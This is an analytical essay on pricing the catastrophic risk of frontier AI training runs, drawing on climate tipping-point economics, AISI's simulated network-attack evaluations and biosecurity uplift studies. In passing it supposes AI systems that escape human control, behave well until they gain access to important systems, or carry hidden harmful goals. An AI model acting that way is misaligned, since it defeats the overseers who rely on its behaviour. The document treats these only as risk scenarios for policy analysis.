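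where 0.236 is the most safety knowledge they can gain per month. More compute helps only up to a point. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 100% makes it 20 times as large but speeds up learning only 2.74 times.

The 17.2-month figure depends on Gan's estimate of how productive safety research is, which is inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated, compliance would take more than 30 months and it would be impossible to keep both promises under any policy. Reaching the 17.2-month minimum would also leave no compute for developing the final model, so Gan looks for a policy that works in practice.

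Under that policy, laboratories spend the first 12 months only on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing capacity has quadrupled by then, so the path takes an eighth of their compute instead of half. They put the rest into safety, and customers receive no service until month 30. Laboratories can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan inferred. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

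At the lower bound of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. These numbers are illustrative, like the rest of the scenario, whose magnitudes Gan calls "judgments, not estimates". They leave out enforcement problems and errors in measuring the hazard.

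The minimum learning time depends on the logarithm of the danger, so it is less sensitive to the danger than the other results are. If the final model were only a fifth as dangerous, with the same ceiling and equally productive research, meeting the ceiling would still take about 10 months with all compute devoted to safety.

Gan compares the choice between a risk ceiling and fixed shares of compute to Weitzman's choice between quantities and prices. With fixed shares, the government knows how long development will take, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling caps the hazard but leaves the delay uncertain. A ceiling expected to delay development by 12 months would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as Gan inferred, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

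A ceiling can increase the probability of catastrophe. Gan tests a ceiling under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, and the results range from lowering the probability by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24. A ceiling slows development mainly in the later stages, when delay can add more risk than it removes.

A monthly ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total hazard either. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, which gives a 77% probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than in the full-speed scenario. The 8% result is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A government would have to limit the cumulative hazard itself to guarantee a low total. A limit of 0.51 would keep the probability at or below 40% however long development took, but developers would still need to do enough safety research to stay within it.

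## How steeply does risk rise with capability?

Setting a charge equal to the harm a run adds requires estimating how quickly danger grows as models improve. The six-run example assumed a fiftyfold jump in the probability of catastrophe between the fifth run and the sixth, and Gan's scenario assumed a ninefold rise in hazard per unit of capability. Neither figure was measured. Gan expects some rise because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape their control. If each of those probabilities doubled, the danger would quadruple. But this reasoning doesn't show how steep the rise actually is.

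### Three curves between compute and catastrophe

Three separate relationships connect compute to catastrophe:

- The capability curve relates training compute to what a model can do in general.
- The task curve relates general capability to how often a model succeeds at a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network.
- The harm curve relates success at dangerous tasks to the probability of a catastrophe.

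The risk elasticity is the product of the elasticities at each step from compute to harm. Suppose 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%, 1% more capability raises task success by 4%, and 1% more task success raises expected harm by 0.8%. The risk elasticity is then 0.5 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the next unit of compute adds 1.6 times as much expected harm as the average unit.

Evidence that models are improving quickly does not by itself show that catastrophic risk is rising quickly. A model might go from always failing at an attack to usually completing it, while the probability of catastrophe barely changes because few people want to attempt the attack or because defenders stop it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) makes this point about misuse in general. It treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, since the harm also depends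 on who uses a model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself.

### How steady progress produces a steep rise

Suppose a dangerous task has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p³². A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 3% of the time. The completion rate rises to 38% at 97% per step and to 72% at 99%. Increasing per-step reliability by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, therefore makes the model 21 times as likely to complete the task.

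The table shows what happens if the error rate at each step keeps halving. The last column assumes that each halving takes four times as much total compute and that expected harm is proportional to the completion rate.

| Error rate per step | Completes all 32 steps | Increase over the row above | Risk elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | | |
| 10% | 3.4% | 43× | 2.7 |
| 5% | 19% | 5.6× | 1.2 |
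| 2.5% | 44% | 2.3× | 0.6 |
| 1.25% | 67% | 1.5× | 0.3 |

Each row in this model brings the same proportional improvement, so there are no sudden jumps. Yet the harm added per unit of compute starts at nearly three times the average and ends at less than a third of it. A charge at the average would be too low while the AI was learning to complete the task and too high once it usually succeeded.

A regulator could also miss the steep part. A model with a 10% error rate completes the task 43 times as often as one with a 20% error rate, but it would still have about a 70% chance of failing ten test attempts in a row, so the regulator would probably see no difference between the two models.

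The calculation depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent. If instead half of all attempts go well, with 99% success at each step, and the other half go badly, with 81%, the average success rate per step is still 90%. But the model completes the task 36% of the time instead of 3%, because the good attempts succeed at nearly every step. With this kind of correlation, the task becomes possible earlier, and the success rate then rises less steeply.

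A single hard step can make the completion rate much lower than the average success rate per step would suggest. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps but manages the remaining one only 10% of the time, its average success rate per step is 97%. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, that average would give a completion rate of about 40%, but the actual rate is 10%. Further progress raises the completion rate only if it helps with the hard step.

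A model is also more likely to finish a long task if it can retry failed steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete a task of about 33 steps 3% of the time. If it detects every failure and can retry each step once, its chance of getting through each step rises to 99%, provided the second try is independent of the first. Its chance of completing the task then rises to 72% without further training.

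Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their steps are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating the correlations directly would be difficult, because a risk model with 32 steps has 496 pairs.

### Steady scores and a simulated attack

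The best evidence for smooth progress is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by about 90% around April 2024, but its September 2026 analysis found a fairly steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

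Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and the index gains a similar number of points with each fivefold increase, including the gains from algorithmic progress. If expected harm were proportional to index points, it would follow the logarithmic curve, and the next unit of compute would add less harm than the average unit. But the index measures capability, and a steady rise in it doesn't imply a steady rise in success at any particular dangerous task.

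An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even if success at each task rises steeply. For example, three tasks might have 8, 32 and 128 independent steps. As the error rate per step falls from 10% to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and about 0.6%, the average completion rate rises from 15% to 29%, 43%, 59% and 74%, or about 15 percentage points per halving. Over the same range, the completion rate for the 128-step task rises from almost zero to 0.1%, 4%, 20% and 45%. If that task is the dangerous one, someone tracking only the average would have little warning of how steeply the risk rises.

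The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured something close to the 32-step example. It built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must complete a chain of tasks, such as exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines, to take sensitive data from a protected database.

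AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a simulated attack. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

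This is the pattern the 32-step calculation predicts. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by about 40%, while full completions rose from 0 to 3 in 10 attempts. However, ten attempts per model are too few to measure how steeply completions rise with capability. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview (3 against 6) about 37% of the time, and a gap as large as 0 against 3 about 21% of the time. Only the gap between Opus 4.6 and the second version of Mythos Preview (0 against 6) is hard to explain by chance, with a probability of about 1%.

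The results also provide a rough check on whether the steps are independent. If all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95% of the time and finish 22% of its attempts. A model that averaged 22 steps would succeed at each step about 98% of the time and finish 46%. The models finished 0 and 3 attempts, compared with an expected 2 and 5. Some of the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, although chance could explain the difference.

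AISI doesn't report how much training compute each model used, so these results don't give a slope per unit of training compute. Compute used during the attack also matters. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

A separate set of shorter tasks gives a longer record. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The newest models succeed at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tasks can no longer measure these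 models' limits well.

Neither task length nor index points measure harm, and the same progress can look much steeper in one unit than in the other. A doubling of task length every few months could describe the same progress as a rise of 14 index points a year. If each doubling adds a fixed number of points, task length grows exponentially while the index rises in a straight line.

The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. If defenders would stop most attacks around the tenth step, going from 16 steps to 32 in an undefended network would change the danger much less than the completion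 rate suggests.

### From a laboratory skill to an epidemic

The most detailed estimates of the harm curve concern epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or in an attack. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

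| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are protections against users who try to get around a model's safety rules, and a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added. The corrective charge for a model could therefore differ almost tenfold depending on the safeguards, even if its capability stayed the same. The developer would not control all of that difference, because other companies would do the screening.

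The estimates don't form a consistent curve. An AI model that matches experts on a written test raises the estimated risk slightly more than one that enables half of non-experts to make the virus, although making the virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. The difference may be noise, or the experts who gave the estimates may have assumed that a model that passed the test would have other dangerous abilities.

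The first of these capabilities also arrived much sooner than expected. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional estimate was right, the risk for 2028 should have been about 1.5% from then on, unless safeguards reduced it.

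After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 experts and forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, without the fivefold rise that the first group had forecast if an AI matched the virologists. However, the respondents were different, the later survey used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and some people may have expected safeguards to work.

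A randomized trial gives a reason to doubt that the written test predicts laboratory performance well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model how to build a virus. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other half had only the internet. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

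Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of significance.

In contrast, Scale AI found in a computer-only study that non-experts with AI models beat a group with only internet access on nearly all biology tasks and sometimes beat experts. An AI model can improve someone's written answers without giving them the hands-on skills a laboratory requires. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

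The trial doesn't show that the models had no effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

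If AI raised success 1.4-fold at each of the three core tasks and the tasks were independent, it would raise completion of the whole sequence about 2.9-fold. In the same analysis, however, the estimated increase for the whole sequence was about 1.3-fold, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The range is wide, but the result doesn't suggest that small gains multiplied into a large one, as they do in the 32-step calculation.

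The trial is more than a year old, and the models it tested are well behind the frontier. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for newer or better-equipped systems.

The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would pass a biology test, and forecasters had overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so a charge based on both forecasts would have reflected both errors.

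Parry and colleagues also asked people what outbreak risk they would expect if a later trial had a different result. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The increase is almost linear: each extra percentage point of laboratory success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk between 5% and 25%, and about 0.024 between 25% and 50%.

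If the line is right, the danger AI adds is roughly proportional to the success it adds, and any steep rise would have to come from the task curve or the capability curve. But a straight line through group medians doesn't mean each forecaster expects one. Some may believe in a threshold, and if they place it at different points, their combined answers can look smooth.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calculates the harm curve from its parts. The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups, and its main steps are

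annual epidemic risk ≈ people able to carry out an attack × share who try in a year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

In one scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make influenza virus and helps attackers plan. The estimated number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the estimated annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. One reason is that Righetti expects biologists with doctorates, many of whom already have the skills, to be more likely to attempt an attack than people who gain the skills from AI. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

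Righetti estimates the additional harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. A corrective charge needs an estimate like this, but the 90% range for the annual probability in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%. A charge based on the top of that range would be about 85 times as high as one based on the bottom.

The model can't be used to determine how steeply harm rises with capability, because multiplying these factors makes risk proportional to the number of capable people unless the other factors change too. A threshold could appear only if Righetti built one in, for example by assuming that many more people attempt attacks after hearing of a successful one. The model also covers only misuse by people, so it can't be used to estimate how steeply the risk of an AI escaping human control, the catastrophe in Gan's scenario, rises with capability.

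### Developers' capability thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which mark where a developer has decided to act, not where danger has been measured to jump. Under a typical framework, the developer must strengthen security or safeguards, or pause deployment, when a model reaches a threshold. Jackson and colleagues note that most thresholds are defined qualitatively, such as by whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

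Developers may also treat a threshold as crossed because they can't show that it hasn't been. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices making such weapons. This precaution is sensible, but it reflects uncertainty about the models rather than a measured increase in danger.

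A developer can set a decision threshold on a risk curve that has no jump. For example, a regulator might want stronger safeguards once the annual risk of an outbreak reaches 1%. On the line from the forecasters' answers, the risk reaches that level when about 37.5% of novices complete the core laboratory tasks. The estimated risk is 0.99% at 37% and 1.01% at 38%. The duties change at the threshold even though the estimated risk is almost the same on either side, so a charge that rose sharply there would be wrong for models just above and just below it.

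A threshold can also change the risk. If a developer adds strong safeguards when a model crosses the threshold, the model just above it may be safer than the one just below. In the 2025 survey, safeguards lowered the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. A regulator who compared released models might then wrongly conclude that more capability made them safer.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, accounting for how developers release a model and how it could lead to damage. This would tie the thresholds more closely to the quantity needed to set a charge. The paper suggests a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though with large uncertainties. For biological risks, it identifies expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage as a key missing input.

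The danger may still have real thresholds. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that causes no loss until some quantity, such as training compute, passes a critical value, after which the loss can become extremely large. Under these assumptions, the probability of an extreme loss is nearly the same as the probability of crossing the critical value. The model contains no data and assumes that the threshold exists.

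It may be a mistake to look for a threshold in capability alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) establishes no universal capability level that separates useful assistance from existential danger. It attributes the danger to capability combined with other factors, including autonomy, access to other systems and the ability to keep operating. A model with access to a power grid could then be much more dangerous than an equally capable one without it, but a charge based on test scores would be the same for both.

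### The missing record of outcomes

Researchers who estimate AI risk have to use expert judgement to relate test scores to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a direct mapping from capability to risk desirable but uses experts as an intermediate step. The experts consider the hardest benchmark tasks a model can solve, infer what else it could probably do, and estimate how this changes each part of a possible attack. The method makes the assumptions visible, but the experts' estimates still determine how steeply risk rises with capability.

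Jackson and colleagues compare models of AI catastrophe with flood models, which insurers can check against records of past floods. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for enough catastrophes to test the models would defeat their purpose. The models may also leave out important routes to disaster, so participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current estimates might be lower bounds.

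Several imperfect models might rank safeguards in the same order by how much they reduce risk, even if their estimates of total damage differ widely. That ranking would help a government choose between safeguards, but it wouldn't provide the size of the added harm, which is needed to set a corrective charge, or the ratio between the harms of two runs, which is the minimum needed for Christoph's risk multiplier.

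Better trials could measure more of the task curve and show how often models or their users succeed under more realistic conditions. For example, researchers could repeat the laboratory study with current models and more participants, or add active defenders to the simulated networks, as AISI plans to do. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from task success would still require forecasts, because no dataset links a model's capability to a measured probability of catastrophe.

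## What does a safely completed run teach?

Every frontier run so far has ended without a catastrophe. How far this record supports the conclusion that the levels reached so far are safe, or that the next is probably safe too, depends on what people believed about the danger before the first run.

In the simplest case, a run causes a catastrophe immediately if it crosses some unknown threshold of capability, and otherwise does no harm. Each safe run then rules out a threshold below the level of capability it reached.

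### The chance that the next step crosses

Divide a range of capability into N equal steps. Let p be the probability, before anyone takes the first step, that the threshold lies somewhere in the range. If every step is equally likely to contain it, each has a probability of p/N. The chance of getting through the first k steps safely is 1 − kp/N. Given that this has happened, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the next step crosses = (p/N) / (1 − kp/N) = p / (N − kp).

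The table applies this to ten steps. The threshold is certain to lie in the range in the second column and has a 20% chance of doing so in the third. The chance is also about 20% in the last column, but half of that probability falls on the first step, a quarter on the second, and so on.

| Step about to be taken | Threshold certain | 20% chance, spread evenly | 20% chance, mostly in early steps |
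|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 20% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 50% | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 100% | 2.4% | 0.02% |

A safe step leaves fewer places where the threshold could be, which makes each remaining step more dangerous, but it also makes it less likely that the range contains a threshold at all. If the range is certain to contain one, only the first effect applies, and the last step is sure to cross the threshold if all the earlier steps were safe. In the third column, the two effects nearly cancel. After nine safe steps, the chance that the range contains a threshold has fallen from 20% to 2.4%, but all of that chance now falls on the tenth step.

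The same safe record supports three different changes in the charge for a step. With a $10 trillion loss, the charge rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in the second column and from $200bn to $244bn in the third, but falls from $1 trillion to about $2bn in the last.

The record is some evidence about which column is right. Nine safe steps had a 10% chance of occurring if the threshold was certain and an 82% chance if its probability was 20%, spread evenly. Someone who began with equal confidence in those two views should now favour the second by about eight to one, but should still put the risk of the tenth step at 13%, because that step is certain to cause a catastrophe if the first view is right. The record can barely distinguish the last two columns, where nine safe steps had an 82% and an 80% chance, even though the risk of the tenth step differs between them by a factor of 100.

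We can settle that difference only with a reason to expect the danger at one level rather than another. Someone who thinks more capable models are more likely to escape control would put most of the 20% on the later steps, and the risk would then rise faster than in the third column.

The rising charge in the second column also depends on developers being able to stop. Before the first step, every step has the same 10% chance of containing the threshold, so a developer that commits in advance to a number of steps could pay a flat $1 trillion for each. A developer that decides again after each safe step should face the rising charge, because if it takes the ninth step after eight safe ones, it is choosing a 50% risk.

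### How climate economists price an unknown threshold

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate change, where warming might trigger a tipping point, an irreversible shift such as the loss of an ice sheet. The corrective charge is a carbon tax equal to the harm that one more tonne of emissions does.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, add an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper bound. The chance of crossing it in a given year is therefore

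hazard = (next temperature − current temperature) / (upper bound − current temperature),

or zero if the temperature doesn't rise. Their base case sets the upper bound at 4.27°C of warming. A tenth of a degree then carries a risk of about 2.8% at the 2005 temperature and 6.8% at 2.8°C, if the world gets there safely.

To price this risk, Lemoine and Traeger separate two ways in which emissions add to the expected loss. If h is the chance of tipping and L is the loss it would cause, a small change in the expected loss is

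change in (h × L) = (change in h) × L + h × (change in L).

They call the first part the marginal hazard effect and the second the differential welfare impact. The same split applies to a training run. Suppose a $10 trillion catastrophe already has a 2% chance of happening, and one more run would raise the chance to 2.5% and the loss to $11 trillion. The higher chance adds $50bn of expected harm, and the larger loss adds $20bn. The interaction between the two adds another $5bn, so the charge for the run should be $75bn.

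The second part can be negative. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted state that expects its creditors to write off some of its debt after a crisis. Borrowing more makes the crisis more likely, but if it happens, the state will repay only a fraction of what it borrowed.

In their simulations, the optimal carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide without tipping points. It rises to $13.50 if crossing the threshold would make the climate much more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and to $14 if it would greatly weaken the forests and oceans that absorb the gas. Across the base cases, tipping points raise the near-term tax by up to 45%. Their later article, *Watch Your Step* (2014), gives a range of 25% to 40%, according to Wiskich (2019) in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*.

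The tax also depends on where the threshold is assumed to lie. It rises to as much as $16.50 when Lemoine and Traeger lower the threshold's upper bound to 3°C. As they raise the bound towards 9°C, the tax approaches its level without tipping points, because a wider range puts less probability on each degree.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) report a much larger effect in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*. In their main tipping case, a tonne of carbon does $189 of harm (about $52 per tonne of carbon dioxide), five times the $38 they find without tipping. The tipping event is fairly mild, with an expected loss of 5% of output that develops over about 50 years.

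But most of the fivefold difference comes from preferences rather than tipping. The $38 case assumes that people are less willing to give up consumption now for consumption later. With the same preferences as in the $189 case, the figure without tipping is $94, so tipping only doubles it. With the preferences of the $38 case, tipping raises the harm from $37 to between $48 and $55, depending on how much people dislike risk. This increase of 30% to 49% is close to Lemoine and Traeger's result.

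These percentages don't transfer to AI because they compare tipping with the ordinary damage from gradual warming, and catastrophic risk from training runs has no such baseline. The method for updating a charge after each safe step does transfer, as does a warning about its extreme results. In Wiskich's 2019 model, the tax approaches infinity as the temperature nears the upper bound without tipping. Wiskich calls this an artefact of assuming that a threshold certainly exists below the bound. The 100% in the first table comes from the same assumption.

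Wiskich also finds that learning from safe experience lowers the tax while the temperature is well below the bound. This is consistent with a hazard that rises after every safe step, because the comparison is with a world where people can't tell whether the climate has already tipped. In that world, each rise in temperature makes it more likely that damage is already severe, in which case further warming would do more harm. Learning that the climate hasn't tipped removes this concern, and far from the bound this lowers the tax by more than the slightly greater risk of the next step raises it.

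A threshold also makes the risk added by the next unit larger than the risk avoided by giving up the last one. At a new record temperature, emitting one more tonne risks tipping the climate, but emitting one tonne less avoids no such risk, because the world has already reached that temperature safely. Lemoine and Traeger show that if temperature responded to emissions immediately, the best policy would hold it at the highest safe level for most of the next century. This plateau disappears in their full model because the climate responds slowly. An AI developer can stop at a given capability much more easily than the world can stop at a given temperature, so the plateau may fit training runs better.

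### When the catastrophe may happen anyway

A marginal charge can fall because the danger is high. Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, calls this the inevitability effect. If a tipping event can happen only once, warming in 2100 adds to the risk only if the event hasn't happened by then. A hotter forecast makes the event more likely to have happened already, which lowers the charge on emissions today.

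Wiskich compares this with a model in which tipping can happen repeatedly. Allowing only one event lowers the initial carbon dioxide tax by 7% in a scenario with little further warming and by 13% in a hotter one. Once temperatures have stabilised, the reductions are 2% and 41%. Wiskich notes that the effect could reinforce itself, since a lower tax leads to more warming, which makes tipping more likely and lowers the tax again.

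If a tipping event can't recur and its damage is fixed, the charge for tipping risk is zero after the event, because nothing is left to prevent. If the damage continues to grow with temperature, the charge rises after tipping instead. For AI, the charge would be zero after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but not after an AI-assisted epidemic, because another epidemic could follow.

For training runs, this discount normally disappears once the world has survived the earlier runs, so it shouldn't reduce the risk attributed to the next one. It remains only if an earlier run may have started a catastrophe that nobody has noticed yet.

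### What a second run at the same level should pay

If danger depends only on the highest capability reached, and harm appears at once, a second run at the same level adds no risk and should not be charged. Lemoine and Traeger's climate model likewise assigns zero hazard to temperatures that have already been reached, and charging only frontier runs relies on the same reasoning. The reasoning changes if harm takes time to appear.

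Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a stock, such as greenhouse gases, that may trigger a catastrophe whenever it reaches a new high. The catastrophe follows after a random delay, so at any time one may already have been triggered. They call this possibility the legacy of the past, and calculate its probability from people's initial beliefs and the history of the stock. An AI catastrophe could be delayed if a model behaved well until it gained access to important systems, or if thieves copied a model and took a year to find a use for it.

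The history matters because steps taken in quick succession leave little time for the harm to appear. The example here is the ten-step case in which the threshold certainly exists, with five steps complete and no catastrophe so far. In the two delayed cases, half of all triggered catastrophes appear within a year, and half of those remaining appear in each later year.

| Timing of harm and of earlier steps | Chance that a catastrophe is under way | Risk added by the sixth step | Charge for the sixth step ($bn) |
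|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears at once | 0% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Harm is delayed, steps one year apart | 28% | 14% | 1,440 |
| Harm is delayed, steps one month apart | 47% | 11% | 1,060 |

The fastest developers have created the most dangerous situation but receive the smallest bill for the sixth step. This is the inevitability effect. The bill is correct for that step, because there is a 47% chance that the step can do no further harm. The fastest developers don't pay less in expectation, because before the first step the expected payment for the sixth is $1,000bn in every row. With immediate harm, there is only a 50% chance that anyone will survive to receive the $2,000bn bill, while the fastest developers' $1,060bn bill has a 95% chance of arriving.

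If the fast developers then wait a year and nothing happens, the chance that a catastrophe is under way falls from 47% to 31%. The charge for the sixth step rises to about $1,380bn, because the step puts more at risk if a catastrophe is less likely to be under way already. *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, an earlier paper on the problem by Salanié and Liski, finds that the best policies can involve rapid experiments followed by cautious waiting. The 2026 paper finds that experiments may stop and later resume.

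A long delay also makes the harm count for less today if the regulator discounts the future. In Wiskich's 2024 example, damage begins 50 years after tipping and takes another 50 to reach its full size. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the delay cuts the charge to about a third of what it would be if the damage were immediate. A two-year delay would cut it by only 3%.

When harm is delayed, a second run at the same level should still incur no charge for crossing the threshold, even though nobody knows whether the level is safe. If the threshold lies below that level, the first run has already crossed it, and the second can't cross it again. The regulator therefore has to collect the full charge for the first run when it takes place, because if it waits to see whether the level is dangerous, there may be no one to collect from.

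This holds only if reaching the level itself triggers the catastrophe. If each new model carries its own risk, for example because it might have hidden harmful goals, the developer of the second model should pay for that model's risk.

### If the risk is random at every level

Cai and colleagues reject the idea of a fixed threshold. In their model, the chance of getting through a year without tipping is

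e^(−0.0035 × degrees above a safe temperature).

At two degrees above the safe temperature, the risk of tipping is about 0.7% a year. A year without tipping doesn't lower the risk for the next year, so if the temperature stayed constant for a century, the chance of tipping would be about 50%.

Whether the level is safe therefore depends on how long the world stays there. In Wiskich's 2024 comparison, if there is a threshold, the charge for tipping risk drops to zero once the temperature stops rising, but if the risk recurs every year, the charge continues. For AI models, a monthly charge would cover recurring risk. It should apply to a second model to the extent that having two in service is more dangerous than having one.

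Training itself could also carry a fresh risk each time. If every run at a given level has an independent 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the charge for the hundredth run should be $200bn, the same as for the first.

In practice, the regulator wouldn't know the rate, and safe runs would gradually lower its estimate. Suppose the risk per run is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, an average of 2%. The table shows how the charge for the next run falls.

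| Safe runs so far | Estimated risk of the next run | Charge ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 200 |
| 1 | 1.96% | 196 |
| 10 | 1.64% | 164 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 18 |

One safe run lowers the charge by only 2%, because a run with a 3.9% risk usually ends safely too. Even after ten safe runs, the regulator should still give the higher rate a 40% chance. Lowering that chance to 2% would take about a hundred safe runs, and frontier runs are rare. The runs would also have to be similar, because a hundred safe runs of weaker models are little evidence of the risk per run for stronger ones.

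The charge for the second run can therefore be anything from zero, if the first run tested a threshold, to almost the full amount, if the first run survived a random risk. If the regulator gives each explanation a 50% chance, and the first run's risk was 2% under both, the charge for the second run should be about $100bn.

### If wider use brings the danger

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, danger depends only on temperature, so the highest temperature reached so far is enough to describe what the world has safely tried. The danger from AI may also depend on how many copies are in use and which systems they can reach, not just on what one copy can do, so an AI that was safe with a thousand copies running may not be safe with a million.

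Suppose a catastrophe requires both a minimum capability and a minimum number of copies, each measured on a ten-step scale, which gives 100 possible pairs of requirements. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that one of these pairs is correct, or 0.2% for each pair.

A developer trains a model at step 5 of the capability scale and runs enough copies to reach step 3 of the other scale. If nothing happens, this rules out 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. A second developer then trains a model of the same capability, and the two models together bring the number of copies to step 6. This tests another 15 pairs, so the added risk is

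(15 × 0.2%) / (1 − 15 × 0.2%) ≈ 3.1%.

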